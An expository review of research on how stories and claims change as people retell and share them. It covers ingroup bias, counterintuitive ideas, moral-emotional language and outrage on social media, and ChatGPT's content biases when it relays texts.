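People seem less likely to pass on bad news when it concerns their own group. In *Cultural dynamics of stereotyping* (Kashima and Kostopoulos, 2004), chains of five people retold a story about a group they belonged to, and the negative information quickly dropped out. The opposite happened in Bebbington and colleagues' chains, presumably because those participants had no reason to feel that the bad events reflected on them.

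Favoritism toward one's own group also seems to spread more readily than hostility toward others. Schmidtke and Kuperman (2024), in *A psycholinguistic study of intergroup bias and its cultural propagation*, ran two experiments with 922 people. They showed participants a few words that supposedly described either their own group or another group, and asked for three more. Each word had a pleasantness rating from 1 to 9, taken from an existing database. The new words averaged 5.92 for people's own group and 5.34 for the other group. When the words they saw were very unpleasant (an average rating of 3), people described their own group about one point more favorably. Descriptions of the other group mostly stayed close to the words provided.

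In the second experiment, 12 of the words from each generation of participants became the examples for the next. Over five generations, praise for people's own group grew faster than criticism of the other. However, participants invented descriptions and didn't have to remember any. Averaging the ratings of single words could also miss a damaging accusation made in mild language.

Information can change along these chains for reasons other than group loyalty. Woźniak, Charbonneau and Knoblich (2026), in *Biases in cultural transmission of information about a minimal ingroup*, told 180 people that they belonged to one of two imaginary villages, Green or Blue. In 18 chains of ten, participants marked a line to pass on what percentage of each village was friendly, lazy and so on. The villages had no history, so old grievances couldn't affect the answers. But participants might still move the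 figures toward what they believed about people in general, for example by describing their own village as friendly because they thought most people were. The researchers therefore asked 51 others how common each trait was. They also had 30 people mark plain numbers on the line to check whether it distorted the answers.

### Memory and belief

People remember social information better, but they don't necessarily believe it more. Before running their chains, Stubbersfield and colleagues had 106 people rate 17 legends and the geology passage, and found no significant correlation between how social a text was and how plausible it seemed. But the plausibility ratings look unreliable. The geology passage, which is true, received the same average rating as the legend about the father and daughter, 3.75 on a scale from 1 (likely) to 7 (very unlikely). Some participants may have read the scale backward.

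*Stereotypes as shared beliefs* (Karasawa et al., 2007) offers some evidence that stereotypes in conversation are connected with belief. It reports a correlation between how stereotypical a conversation was and the judgments of both people in it. The conversations may have changed people's minds, or people may just have said what they already thought.

Retelling can also make a claim sound more certain than it was. One of the legends ended by saying a little boy had "apparently" been the victim of a gang initiation. Most chains lost "apparently" by the second retelling, and some changed "attacked" to "stabbed" or "murdered". Someone late in such a chain would hear a guess stated as fact, which might make the story more believable, although the experiment didn't measure believability.

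### Turning a claim into a story about people

Adding a relationship to a dull text can make the dull parts easier to remember. Stubbersfield and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Owens, Bower and Black, in which participants read five episodes from a student's ordinary day. Some participants also learned that she was pregnant by her professor, which gave them a possible reason for events such as her visit to the doctor, and they remembered significantly more of the episodes.

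When people retell impersonal material, they sometimes turn it into a story about people without being prompted. When Adrian Bangerter sent a description of fertilization through transmission chains, participants increasingly described the sperm and egg as people in conventional male and female roles. A persuader can make this kind of change deliberately, and so can a language model instructed to use storytelling.

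An invented claim might read, "In a trial of a new sleeping pill, 3% of users were drowsy the next day, mostly those who took it after midnight." As a story about people, it might become: "Maria couldn't sleep the night before her job interview, so her sister gave her one of her own sleeping pills. Maria fell asleep in front of the interviewer, and the sisters haven't spoken since."

People would probably remember the story better, but it no longer contains the 3% or the detail about midnight. The only user in the story has a side effect that 97% of users avoided. The story also has someone to blame, and after a few retellings it might be entirely about the sisters. Even if every sentence were true, a listener would probably understand the risk less accurately than someone who half remembered the trial. Making the plot depend on the number could protect it, for example by having Maria's sister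 promise that only three people in a hundred get drowsy.

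## Counterintuitive content

Myths, fairy tales and religious stories are full of things that can't happen, such as wolves that talk and statues that weep. One explanation for their popularity is that people find an idea memorable when it breaks their expectations about a kind of thing.

People automatically expect different things of other people, animals, plants and objects. Someone who learns only that a tayra is an animal will assume that it eats, grows, eventually dies and can't be in two places at once. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer argued in *Religious Ontologies and the Bounds of Sense* that most religious ideas stand out because they violate expectations like these.

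An idea is counterintuitive, in this sense, if it breaks an expectation about a whole kind of thing. According to *Memory and Belief in the Transmission of Counterintuitive Content* (Willard, Henrich and Norenzayan, 2016), it can contradict a feature of that kind, as with an object that passes through walls, or borrow a feature from another kind, as with a statue that knows people's thoughts. The expectation may concern physics, biology or psychology. *The Mickey Mouse problem* gives an example of each: a god who is everywhere at once, a superhero who can't die and a mouse that talks.

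A minimally counterintuitive idea breaks one or two such expectations and keeps the rest. A ghost can walk through walls, but it has beliefs and desires like anyone else, so listeners can guess why it haunts a house. *The Memorability of Supernatural Concepts* contrasts a talking dog, which is also minimally counterintuitive, with a highly counterintuitive dog that talks, walks through walls and is in several places at once.

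Three examples show where the boundaries lie:

- A talking tree is minimally counterintuitive, because people don't expect any plant to have a mind or a voice. It is otherwise a normal tree, so it can't run away from a lumberjack, but it might beg for its life.
- A six-legged dog is merely strange. It breaks an expectation about dogs but not about animals, since everyone knows that insects have six legs.
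- A tree that hears prayers only on days that never come breaks the same sort of expectation as the talking tree, but nothing follows from it. Nobody has a reason to pray to it, fear it or tell a story about it.

Boyer and Ramble (2001), in *Cognitive templates for religious concepts*, tested both of these contrasts. In Gabon and Nepal, people recalled violations of expectations about broad categories, such as animals, better than violations of expectations about narrower ones, such as dogs. In another experiment, recall also depended on whether people could draw inferences from the violation, which suggests that they would soon forget the useless tree. *Counterintuitive Pseudoscience Propagates by Exploiting the Mind's Communication Evaluation Mechanisms* gives a similar example, a ghost that knows nothing and cannot affect the world.

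An idea is counterintuitive if it breaks people's expectations about a kind of thing, whether or not it is true. The claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia is false but breaks no such expectation. Willard and colleagues mention magnets and helium balloons as real things that break people's expectations about objects, although hardly anyone finds them surprising anymore.

### Single ideas and whole stories

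Two studies from 2001 provided the main early evidence. In *Spreading non-natural concepts*, Barrett and Nyhof (2001) had 48 American students read unfamiliar folk stories. The students recalled items that violated expectations better than mundane ones. Another 52 students then passed on a written story in a version of the transmission chain, and the counterintuitive items survived better than ordinary or merely bizarre ones. The results were similar when people told the stories aloud, and the advantage remained after three months.

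In the other study, by Boyer and Ramble, one story describes a visit to a museum on another planet, whose exhibits include objects that hide when they are scared. The results were broadly similar in France, Gabon and Nepal, despite large differences in religion. People also recalled ideas with one or two violations better than ideas with too many.

Successful stories contain few counterintuitive ideas, which is odd if such ideas are so memorable. Little Red Riding Hood has only two, the talking wolf and the escape of the girl and her grandmother, alive, from its belly. *Memory and Mystery* (Norenzayan, Atran and colleagues, 2006) proposed that a story as a whole is most memorable when it has a few counterintuitive elements among many ordinary ones. This could be true even if single counterintuitive ideas were not especially memorable, and vice versa.

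To test both claims, they gave 94 American students lists of 18 two-word phrases, of which 0, 5, 9 or 13 were counterintuitive. They made the counterintuitive phrases by swapping words between ordinary ones, so every word could appear in either kind. For example, "thirsty cat" and "closing door" became "closing cat" and "thirsty door".

Contrary to what the earlier studies would predict, students who saw mixed lists remembered the ordinary phrases better than the counterintuitive ones. They scored 63% on the ordinary phrases and 54% on the counterintuitive ones after a few minutes, and 28% and 22% in a surprise test a week later. But after that week, students remembered the list with five counterintuitive phrases best overall. The pattern was similar for the ordinary phrases alone, so a few odd phrases may have helped students remember the others. This resembles Acerbi's assumption that one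 gripping detail helps the rest of a story survive.

The evidence for that list's advantage is weak. The paper reports a *p*-value of 0.05 for the comparison with the other three lists, but its test statistic (*t* = 1.88) corresponds to about 0.06. The list also had no advantage in the first test, a few minutes after the students studied the lists.

Norenzayan and colleagues then looked at 42 tales collected by the Brothers Grimm, half of them popular and half obscure. They measured popularity by Google hits, which ranged from 34,430 for "Cinderella" to 12 for "The Ditmarsh Tale of Lies" across the whole collection. Two raters who didn't know the hypothesis counted the counterintuitive elements in each tale.

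| Counterintuitive elements | Tales | Popular tales |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 2 | 10 | 3 (30%) |
| 2 to 3 | 17 | 13 (76%) |
| More than 3 | 15 | 5 (33%) |

The number of merely bizarre elements, such as a house made of gingerbread, made no difference to a tale's popularity. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers chose the range of two to three counterintuitive elements after seeing where the popular tales clustered, so the range fits these tales better than it would fit a new set. Google hits, the measure of popularity, also partly reflect which tales Disney turned into films.

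Students who read the tales rated those with two or three counterintuitive elements as more memorable and easier to understand. But they didn't find these tales significantly more interesting, and were no more inclined to tell them to friends. So even if the theory is right about what people remember, it may not apply to what they choose to pass on.

### Objections to the theory

According to Willard and colleagues, Purzycki and Upal doubt that counterintuitive ideas differ from other surprising ones. They argue that many supposed violations of intuition contradict only what people have learned about the world. If so, an invisible elephant is just more surprising than a pink one, and people should stop finding either especially memorable once they get used to it.

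Supporters can reply that some expectations appear too early and in too many cultures to have been learned in the ordinary way. Norenzayan and colleagues cite evidence that four-month-old babies already assume that one solid object can't pass through another. This is a good reason to think that the expectations are special, but it doesn't show that breaking them has a special effect on memory.

A direct comparison went against the theory. In *Memory for Expectation-Violating Concepts*, Porubanova, Shaw and colleagues (2014) briefly showed 75 Czech and American students 16 ordinary phrases ("galloping pony"), 16 that broke cultural expectations ("illiterate teacher") and 16 counterintuitive ones ("speaking cat"). The students recalled an average of 6.2 of the culturally odd phrases, 4.1 of the ordinary ones and 3.3 of the counterintuitive ones. About a month later, they recognized 8.2 of the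 culturally odd phrases, 6.7 of the counterintuitive ones and 5.6 of the ordinary ones. The counterintuitive phrases now did better than the ordinary ones, as the theory would predict, but the culturally odd ones still did best. Recognizing a phrase is easier than recalling it, so the change may be due to the kind of test and not the delay.

Both kinds of odd phrase were more memorable when they were about a person or an animal. Gods, ghosts and talking wolves all have minds, so some of their appeal could come from people's preference for social information.

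Another problem is that researchers have to decide what counts as a violation. Porubanova and colleagues classified "flying waiter" and "talking train" as counterintuitive, but both could describe ordinary things, since flight attendants serve drinks in the air and trains announce the next stop. Norenzayan and colleagues' list included "sleeping parable", which is hard to picture. Students might forget it because it means nothing to them, which wouldn't tell us much about how well people remember ideas like ghosts. The researchers did check that people found their counterintuitive phrases much less natural than the ordinary ones, but people would also find nonsense unnatural.

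The conflicting results may also depend on context. *Recall of 'counterintuitive' concepts* reports that people remembered concepts much better in a narrative than in isolation, which could explain why word lists and stories give different results. Norenzayan and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies found an advantage for counterintuitive concepts because participants expected strange events or were trying to tell an interesting story. But Willard and colleagues cite experiments in which the advantage disappeared when a story was science fiction or began with "In a dream", presumably because readers expected strange events. The same expectation can't easily explain both findings.

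Willard and colleagues ran three memory experiments. With Boyer and Ramble's museum story, participants recalled an average of 3.3 of the 12 counterintuitive exhibits and 2.3 of the 12 ordinary ones. The gap was smaller but still significant a week later. Counterintuitive content had no memory advantage in specially written folktales, and the result for short science news stories depended on the statistical method. The museum story produced the clearest effect, which counts slightly against the critics because the museum is on another planet, where readers should expect oddities.

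The same experiments also gave the critics some support. People who readily attribute human qualities to animals and machines tended to remember humanlike objects less well, as expected if familiarity makes such ideas less striking. But the effect varied between experiments, and in one experiment they also remembered ordinary descriptions of people less well.

### Counterintuitive content compared with other content

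In an experiment that also varied the storyteller's accent, Berl and colleagues compared counterintuitive content with five other types in the same stories: social, survival-related, emotional, moral and "rational" (statements about cause and effect). They first measured how common each type was in five real creation stories, including Genesis and a Hawaiian story. A professional author then wrote two new stories, which the researchers edited until the proportions matched those in the real ones. In one new story, a child abandoned by its parents shapes a rugged landscape and its creatures. In the other, two jealous seafaring siblings compete for the friendship of the people they have created.

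Of the 163 participants, 72 were British and 91 American. The high-prestige accent was always Received Pronunciation, the traditional standard accent of England. The low-prestige accent was West Country for British participants and inland Southern for Americans. On average, participants recalled only 14% of the propositions.

Berl and colleagues estimated the effect of each factor while taking the others into account. Biologically counterintuitive content, such as one animal turning into another, multiplied the odds of recall by 7.6 (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 14.6). Negative emotional content had the next largest effect, followed by social content and then survival-related content, which multiplied the odds by 1.9 (1.2 to 2.8). The prestigious accent multiplied them by 1.16 (1.11 to 1.22). If an ordinary detail has a 10% chance of recall, these figures imply a 46% chance for a biologically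 counterintuitive detail, 17% for one about survival and 11% for an ordinary detail in a prestigious accent.

The accent helped most with details that belonged to none of the six types. Listeners may pay attention to a speaker's status mainly when the content gives them no other reason to remember it.

This result is less favorable to the theory than the 7.6 suggests, because only biological violations had an advantage. Participants recalled physical violations about as often as neutral details, and psychological ones less often. The biological violations were also repetitive. In one story, spiders turn into other animals four times in a row, and the repetition may have made this easier to remember. (The language model GPT-3 also favored biologically counterintuitive content when it retold stories.)

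Moral content had the lowest raw recall, at 6.6%, compared with 34% for biologically counterintuitive content. When the researchers controlled for other factors, moral content neither helped nor hurt recall significantly. The moral statements were mostly prohibitions from an invented society, and people might remember their own society's rules better.

These results come from single retellings, and biases that are weak in one retelling can add up over a chain. An early advantage can also reverse, as in Kashima's experiment on stereotypes. The content types, the accent and the other measured factors together explained only about 11% of the variation in recall. Differences between participants and between individual details explained much more.

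### From memory to belief

People can remember an idea well without finding it believable. Their basic expectations usually predict the world well, so they should be skeptical of claims that violate them. In the experiments described above, Willard and colleagues found that participants remembered the counterintuitive museum exhibits better than the ordinary ones but found them less believable. On a seven-point scale, the counterintuitive exhibits averaged 3.5 for believability and the ordinary ones 6.6. The gap was as large a week later.

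This skepticism can be mistaken. Three of the six counterintuitive science news stories were real, and participants found them less believable than the three the researchers had made up. When money was at stake, they bet an average of 61 cents on each ordinary story and 37 cents on each counterintuitive one.

Memory therefore can't explain why people believe in some counterintuitive beings and not others. Researchers call this the Mickey Mouse problem, because people remember Mickey Mouse but don't worship him. Zeus is harder to explain, because people once worshipped him, yet Christians who know his stories well don't believe in him.

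One possible answer is that people are persuaded by what believers do. Joseph Henrich calls an action a credibility-enhancing display if a person would be unlikely to take it without believing what they say. For example, eating a mushroom is good evidence that someone thinks it is safe, and dying for a religion is good evidence of faith. *Cultural transmission and religious belief* treats these displays as a separate mechanism from content biases and from context biases like prestige. They could also help a belief that began in a chatbot conversation spread among people.

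Willard and colleagues tested the idea with the same news stories. Each participant received five one-dollar coins to bet on stories they thought were true, and a correct bet doubled the money. Another person, secretly working for the researchers, argued for either the ordinary or the counterintuitive stories. In some sessions he also bet a dollar on each of the stories he endorsed.

His bets made the odds that participants would bet on the same stories 6.7 times as high, although the estimate is very imprecise (1.8 to 24.7). His arguments alone had no clear effect. Participants bet about $1.30 more on the counterintuitive stories when he had bet on them than when he had only argued for them.

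The researchers didn't ask participants to rate the stories again afterward, so some may have followed the bets without changing their minds. A person who bets on a story might know something about it, so copying the bet is reasonable for someone who is unsure. Religious believers usually see such displays of commitment from people they know, over many years, which could have a much stronger effect than two minutes with a stranger.

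## Moralized content

Moralized content presents something as right or wrong, often with moral emotion such as outrage. Researchers who study how it spreads measure different things. Some look at moral subject matter, meaning stories in which someone deliberately does good or harm. Some count moral-emotional words, such as "hate", "evil" and "shame", which express a moral judgment and an emotion at once. Others look at whether a message or the reactions to it express outrage, the mixture of anger and disgust that people feel at apparent wrongdoing.

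A message can count as moralized on one measure and not on another. "A stranger drove for an hour to return my wallet" has a moral subject, but it expresses no outrage and probably contains no moral-emotional word that a computer would count. "I hate this font" contains a moral-emotional word but isn't about morality. "So the landlord is keeping the deposit AGAIN" plainly expresses outrage, though a word count might miss it.

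### Retelling good and bad deeds

*Social transmission favours the ‘morally good’ over the ‘merely arousing’* (Stubbersfield, Dean and colleagues, 2019) tested whether moral subject matter survives retelling. The study used pairs of very short stories that had the same outcome but differed in whether anyone intended it. In one pair, Nigel finds that his bike has a flat tire and has to walk two miles home in the rain. In the non-moral version a thorn punctured the tire, and in the moral version somebody slashed it. Ten chains of four people each passed on ten stories, some in the moral version and some in the non-moral one.

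The moral versions survived no better than the others. However, 133 other people had rated the stories for moral goodness and badness, and stories rated higher for goodness kept more of their details. Ratings of badness made no difference. Each extra point of rated goodness multiplied the odds that a detail would survive by about 2.2 (e^0.80). In a second experiment, with new stories and 12 chains of three people, each point multiplied the odds by about 1.5.

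This is surprising because bad events survived better than good ones in Bebbington and colleagues' chains. Participants may have taken more care over stories of good deeds because they knew a stranger would read what they wrote and wanted to make a good impression. When Stubbersfield and colleagues had people only recall the same stories, neither good nor bad deeds had an advantage. This fits Lyons and Kashima's finding that memory alone didn't favor stereotypes.

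The "merely arousing" part of the title has weaker support. In the second experiment, electrodes on participants' palms measured their physical arousal as they read. People tended to retell the more arousing stories less faithfully, but the estimated effect (−0.70) was barely larger than its standard error (0.66), and it shrank to −0.24 when the researchers used a second coder's scores. This result gives little reason to think that arousal helps a story survive, but it doesn't show that arousal hurts.

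The estimated advantage for good deeds holds a story's main emotion constant. In the first experiment, stories that evoked anger or disgust survived better than stories that evoked gratitude or elevation, the uplifting feeling of seeing someone act well. The gentler emotion in a story about kindness might therefore offset the advantage of its goodness, so a typical good deed won't necessarily outlast a typical scandal. When language models relay a text, however, moral disgust tends to get lost. The two experiments also used only ten and eight stories, which is very few for separating the effect of goodness from other differences between the stories.

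Other research on memory also gives little support for a general moral bias. Berl and colleagues compared six types of content in creation stories, and moral content was not among the types that clearly helped recall.

### Moral-emotional words and retweets

The best-known claim about moralized content concerns sharing. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) analyzed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They classified words using two existing dictionaries, one of moral words and one of emotional words. The 159 words in both, such as "hate", counted as moral-emotional. Another 329 were only moral ("duty"), and 819 were only emotional ("fear").

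The researchers counted each kind of word in every tweet and estimated how the counts related to retweets:

log(expected retweets) = *a* + *b*₁ × moral words + *b*₂ × emotional words + *b*₃ × moral-emotional words + controls.

The controls were the author's number of followers, whether Twitter had verified the account, and whether the tweet included a link or other media. The researchers used a negative binomial model, which suits counts that are mostly zero but occasionally very large, and at least 70% of the tweets on each topic had no retweets. Because the model predicts the logarithm of the expected number of retweets, each extra moral-emotional word multiplies that number by e^*b*₃. This multiplier averaged 1.20, so a tweet expected to get 10 retweets without any moral-emotional words would be expected to get 12 with one and 14.4 with two.

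| Topic | Moral words | Emotional words | All moral-emotional words | Negative ones only | Positive ones only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.09 |
| Same-sex marriage | 0.99 | 1.15 | 1.17 | 0.87 | 1.92 |
| Climate change | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.31 | 1.03 |

Purely moral words made almost no difference, and purely emotional words mattered less than words that were both moral and emotional. The last two columns suggest that negativity bias doesn't fully explain this. Most tweets about same-sex marriage at the time celebrated it, often with the hashtag #lovewins, and people retweeted positive moral language more and negative moral language less. The pattern was reversed for climate change. People may prefer whichever moral emotion already dominates a topic.

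Moral-emotional words also increased the spread of tweets more among users on the author's political side than among those on the other side. Each word's effect was about 20% greater within the author's side for tweets about gun control and 34% greater for those about climate change, with no clear difference for same-sex marriage.

Brady and colleagues called the phenomenon "moral contagion". The name suggests that moral language causes retweets, but the data can't show this. Committed activists, for example, might use more moral language and also have followers who are more eager to retweet, which follower counts wouldn't measure.

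### The letters X, Y and Z

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced the original results from the original data and then applied the same method to six other sets of tweets. They also tested an absurd alternative, "XYZ contagion", by counting how many times the letters X, Y and Z appeared in each tweet.

| Subject of the tweets | Tweets | Multiplier per moral-emotional word | Multiplier per X, Y or Z |
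|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 172,697 | 1.15 | 1.08 |
| #MeToo | 151,035 | 0.91 | 1.13 |
| Mueller report | 39,068 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| 2016 US election | 8,233 | 1.02 (not significant) | 1.01 |
| Brexit result | 5,660 | 0.89 (not significant) | 1.00 (not significant) |
| Women's March | 3,778 | 1.01 (not significant) | 0.89 |

Moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two of the six sets, and in the #MeToo tweets they predicted less. When the researchers added the original study's controls, the effect also disappeared for COVID-19. The three letters predicted more sharing in four sets, and in five they were a better predictor than moral-emotional words alone.

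It is implausible that people retweet a message because it contains the letter Y. The letters may predict sharing only because they correlate with something else, such as a tweet's length, and the same may be true of moral-emotional words. In a dataset this large, almost any feature of a message can have a statistically significant correlation with sharing, so a significant correlation is weak evidence that the feature causes sharing.

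The results also depended on choices that researchers could reasonably make either way. A few viral tweets can dominate the data, and there is no obvious rule for whether to exclude a tweet with 100,000 retweets as an outlier or keep it as an example of what the study is about. Burton and colleagues therefore ran dozens of versions of the analysis on each of the three largest datasets, with and without various controls and with the top 10, 100 or 1,000 tweets removed. Depending on the version and the dataset, moral-emotional words increased sharing, reduced it or made no difference.

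The word counts were also unreliable. The dictionaries predicted fairly well which #MeToo tweets human readers would consider moral, but they did barely better than chance on a collection of hate speech. Counting words can't easily separate different senses of the same word, such as "kind" in "be kind to your dog" and "what kind of dog is that?"

Some of the six datasets were poor tests, though. The election set contained only tweets with more than 1,000 retweets, so the researchers were comparing popular tweets with even more popular ones, and the Women's March set was small. Burton and colleagues allow that moral contagion may exist, but they object to inferring it from observational data without experiments.

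### The reply and newer measurements

William Brady and Jay Van Bavel, two of the five original researchers, replied with new colleagues in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025). After preregistering their plan, they repeated the original analysis on 849,266 new messages and found that each moral-emotional word was associated with 15% more sharing. They had first announced these results in 2021. The new topics included Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the Supreme Court, the killing of George Floyd and mask-wearing during the pandemic (Hendrix, 2021, *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter*).

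The team also combined 27 studies from five laboratories, with about 4.8 million observations, and found an average increase of 12% per word (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%). This largely establishes that the correlation exists on average and suggests that the original figure of 20% was too high.

Combining many correlational studies gives a more precise correlation but doesn't settle what causes it. Registering the analysis plan in advance doesn't settle this either. As Burton and colleagues pointed out, preregistration stops researchers from picking the analysis they like best, but another defensible analysis could still give a different answer.

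Another possibility is that counting words is too crude a way to detect moral content. In *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, a project still in progress, Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) had a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, judge whether tweets on the three original topics and the critics' six had moral content. Moral content predicted significantly more retweets in seven of the nine sets. Some multipliers were very large, such as 3.35 for COVID-19 and 3.73 for gun control, and the result for #MeToo changed from negative to positive (1.92).

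The larger figures probably compare a moral tweet with a non-moral one, whereas the earlier multipliers were for a single extra word, so the earlier studies didn't necessarily underestimate the effect. The language model was also only slightly better than the dictionaries at detecting moral content (72% accuracy against 68% to 70%), so better measurement alone is unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

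Cheng and colleagues controlled for emotional and moral-emotional words, so moral content seems to predict sharing even without the emotional language that the original theory considered essential. This is a problem for the theory, and it makes it harder to say which part of a moral message attracts retweets.

### How likes teach people to express outrage

*The MAD Model of Moral Contagion*, by Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel, attributes the spread of moralized content to motivation, attention and design. According to the summary in *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, people share moral-emotional posts to reinforce their group identity, the posts catch people's attention, and platform features such as likes and ranking algorithms strengthen both tendencies.

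Likes can also change what people write in the first place. Brady and McLoughlin (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, studied 7,331 Twitter users and their 12.7 million tweets, and ran two experiments with a total of 240 people. Their results suggest the following sequence:

1. Someone posts an angry message about an apparent wrong and gets more likes and shares than usual.
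2. The person learns that outrage brings approval.
3. The person becomes more likely to express outrage in later posts.
4. Other users see more outrage in their network, take it as the normal way to talk there and express more of it themselves.

A standard learning rule from psychology shows how the second step could work:

new expectation = old expectation + *α* × (likes received − old expectation).

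Here *α* is the speed of learning. Suppose someone expects 10 likes from any post, and *α* is 0.3. If an outraged post gets 30 likes, the person will expect 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 16 from the next one, and about 20 after that if it also gets 30. They still expect 10 from a calm post, so they now have more reason to post outrage, even if they are no angrier than before.

These numbers are invented, but there is independent evidence that people on social media learn in roughly this way. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* reports that models of reward learning, first developed to explain animal behavior, could account for how people posted in four large online datasets. In an experiment, changing the rate of rewards changed how long people waited before posting.

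The British Psychological Society's *"Liking" outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future* reports that feedback affected people in moderate networks more than people in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage is more common. One possible reason is that people in extreme networks already expected outrage to be well received, so they learned little from more likes. If so, likes change the tone most in networks that are still fairly calm.

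Users also matched the norms of their networks more closely than their own preferences would predict. The posts in a network can therefore become angrier than its members are, and anyone who judges public opinion by those posts will overestimate how outraged people feel. Feeds that rank posts by engagement would increase this error by showing the angriest posts to more people.

### Outrage and misinformation

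Outrage could hinder the spread of misinformation if people check inflammatory claims more carefully before sharing them, or help it if they care more about condemning something than about whether it happened. McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) tested these possibilities in *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, using more than a million Facebook links, 44,529 tweets and two experiments.

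For the Facebook and Twitter data, the researchers classified links by the quality of the website, as judged by professional organizations. Links from misinformation sources provoked more outrage than links from trustworthy sources on both platforms. On Twitter, the odds that a response contained outrage were on average 1.86 times as high. The result also held when the researchers compared links posted by the same users, so it wasn't just because the two kinds of link circulate among different people.

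Links and tweets that provoked more outrage also got more shares, whether their sources were trustworthy or not. On Facebook, the relationship was slightly stronger for misinformation. On Twitter, it was stronger for misinformation in two datasets and weaker in a third. So the link between outrage and sharing doesn't seem to be consistently stronger for misinformation than for trustworthy content. Misinformation may benefit mainly because it provokes more outrage.

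The website an article comes from is an imperfect guide to whether the article is true. Facebook's "angry" reaction also measures outrage imperfectly, since some people may click it because the article is false. A ranking algorithm could still treat the click as engagement and show the article to more people.

The experiments avoided these problems by using headlines that the website Snopes had individually fact-checked. In one, 730 Americans each saw 20 headlines and rated how likely they would be to share them. Half of the headlines had provoked a lot of outrage in earlier tests. People were more willing to share these, by about the same amount whether they were true or false.

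This is the kind of controlled evidence that Burton and colleagues had asked for, although it concerns outrage rather than moral-emotional words. It is somewhat limited because the participants only said what they would share. The researchers also chose different headlines for the two conditions instead of rewriting the same ones, so the outrageous headlines may have been more shareable for other reasons, such as being more surprising.

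### Does more sharing mean more belief?

In the second experiment, McLoughlin and colleagues asked another 745 people to rate the accuracy of headlines that varied in the same way. Outrage made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the headlines were or how well they told true from false. Outrage therefore increased willingness to share without detectably increasing belief, which suggests that a widely shared message is not necessarily persuasive.

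However, the evidence that outrage has no effect on discernment is weak. On average, people rated true headlines 0.65 higher than false ones. The estimated effect of outrage on this gap was 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.38 to 0.68. The experiment therefore can't rule out that outrage made people considerably better or somewhat worse at spotting false headlines.

People have many reasons to share a claim without being convinced by it. Sharing a story about the other party's misconduct shows a person's views and loyalty to their own side, whether or not the story is true. If it turns out to be false, they can say they only meant that it would be outrageous if true. Others share a story to attack it.

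Some people share stories they haven't read, so they can't have judged their accuracy very carefully. On Facebook, links with more angry reactions also had more shares from people who hadn't clicked on them. But the same was true of other emotional reactions, so the pattern isn't specific to outrage.

Engagement can reflect hostility. According to *Moralized language predicts hate speech on social media*, tweets by politicians, journalists and activists drew more hate speech in the replies when the tweets contained more moral or moral-emotional words. If success were measured by the number of replies, these hostile replies would count towards it.

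Even when people share a moral message because they agree with it, the message may not change many minds. Moral-emotional tweets spread best among people on the author's own side, many of whom presumably agreed already. If 900 of the 1,000 people who see a message already accept it, it can persuade at most 100. A calmer message with half the audience could persuade more people if it reached more who disagreed.

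Brady and colleagues called for experiments on whether exposure to moral-emotional language changes attitudes and behavior. *The Behavioral Impact of Moral Appeals* (2026), a meta-analysis of messages that invoke moral obligations, describes the evidence that such appeals change behavior as mixed. Persuaders still act as if moral language works. One technique is moral reframing, which recasts a claim in terms of the listener's own values, and language models can use it on request.

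Outrage might still affect belief indirectly. McLoughlin and colleagues cite evidence that people consider those who express outrage more trustworthy. If so, expressing outrage in a post could make readers more inclined to believe its author next time, even if it does little to make that post more credible. Warnings about danger also seem to raise a source's standing.

### The stage at which morality matters

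The moral bias seems to act mainly at the last stage of transmission, when people decide whether to pass a message on. Moral content has no clear advantage in memory. In retelling, only good deeds had an advantage, and only when people were writing for someone else rather than just recalling the stories, so this advantage also seems to depend on what people want to tell others.

The difference in audience could also explain why retelling favored virtue while social media often favors outrage. Participants in the chains were writing for a stranger whose opinions they didn't know, and a story about a good deed is unlikely to offend anyone. Someone tweeting about climate change is writing for followers who mostly agree, and may impress them more by condemning the other side. This is only a plausible guess, because no experiment has compared the two audiences using the same moral stories.

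Political messages that use moral-emotional language are very likely shared more, at least on the American platforms that most of these studies used, although the size of the effect varies a lot between topics. Outrage probably causes some of the sharing, but the evidence for this depends heavily on one experiment that asked people what they would do. There is little evidence that moralizing a claim makes people believe it, but too few studies have measured belief to rule this out.

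## What language models keep and drop when they relay a text

People in a transmission chain retell a story from memory, but a language model has access to the whole text while it writes. Any content bias in an AI relay must therefore come from what the model's training and instructions lead it to include, rather than from forgetting. The models in this section were general-purpose and had not been optimized for persuasion.

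### ChatGPT repeats the human experiments

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave the January 2023 public version of ChatGPT the materials from five experiments on people. They asked it to summarize each story, make it shorter and omit information if necessary. They then gave it its own summary with the same request, and did this twice to make a chain of three steps. They ran five chains for each story.

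The test of threats worked differently. As in Blaine and Boyer's experiment, ChatGPT only chose which statements about a product to pass on.

The table shows how much more of the favored content survived. A difference of 0.117, for example, means ChatGPT kept about 12 percentage points more of the negative events than of the positive ones.

| Comparison | Human experiment | Difference in proportion kept |
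|---|---|---|
| Details that fit gender stereotypes, against details that contradict them | Kashima | 0.058 |
| Negative events, against positive ones | Bebbington and colleagues | 0.117 |
| Ambiguous events that became negative, against other outcomes | Bebbington and colleagues | 0.183 |
| Social information, against non-social | Mesoudi and colleagues | 0.321 |
| Threats, against other statements about a product | Blaine and Boyer | 0.523 |
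| Other faults, against neutral statements | Blaine and Boyer | 0.070 |
| Biologically counterintuitive, social and negative content together, against other types | Berl and colleagues | 0.076 |

These differences all go in the same direction as they do in people. The last one combines three kinds of content, so it doesn't show how well counterintuitive ideas do on their own.

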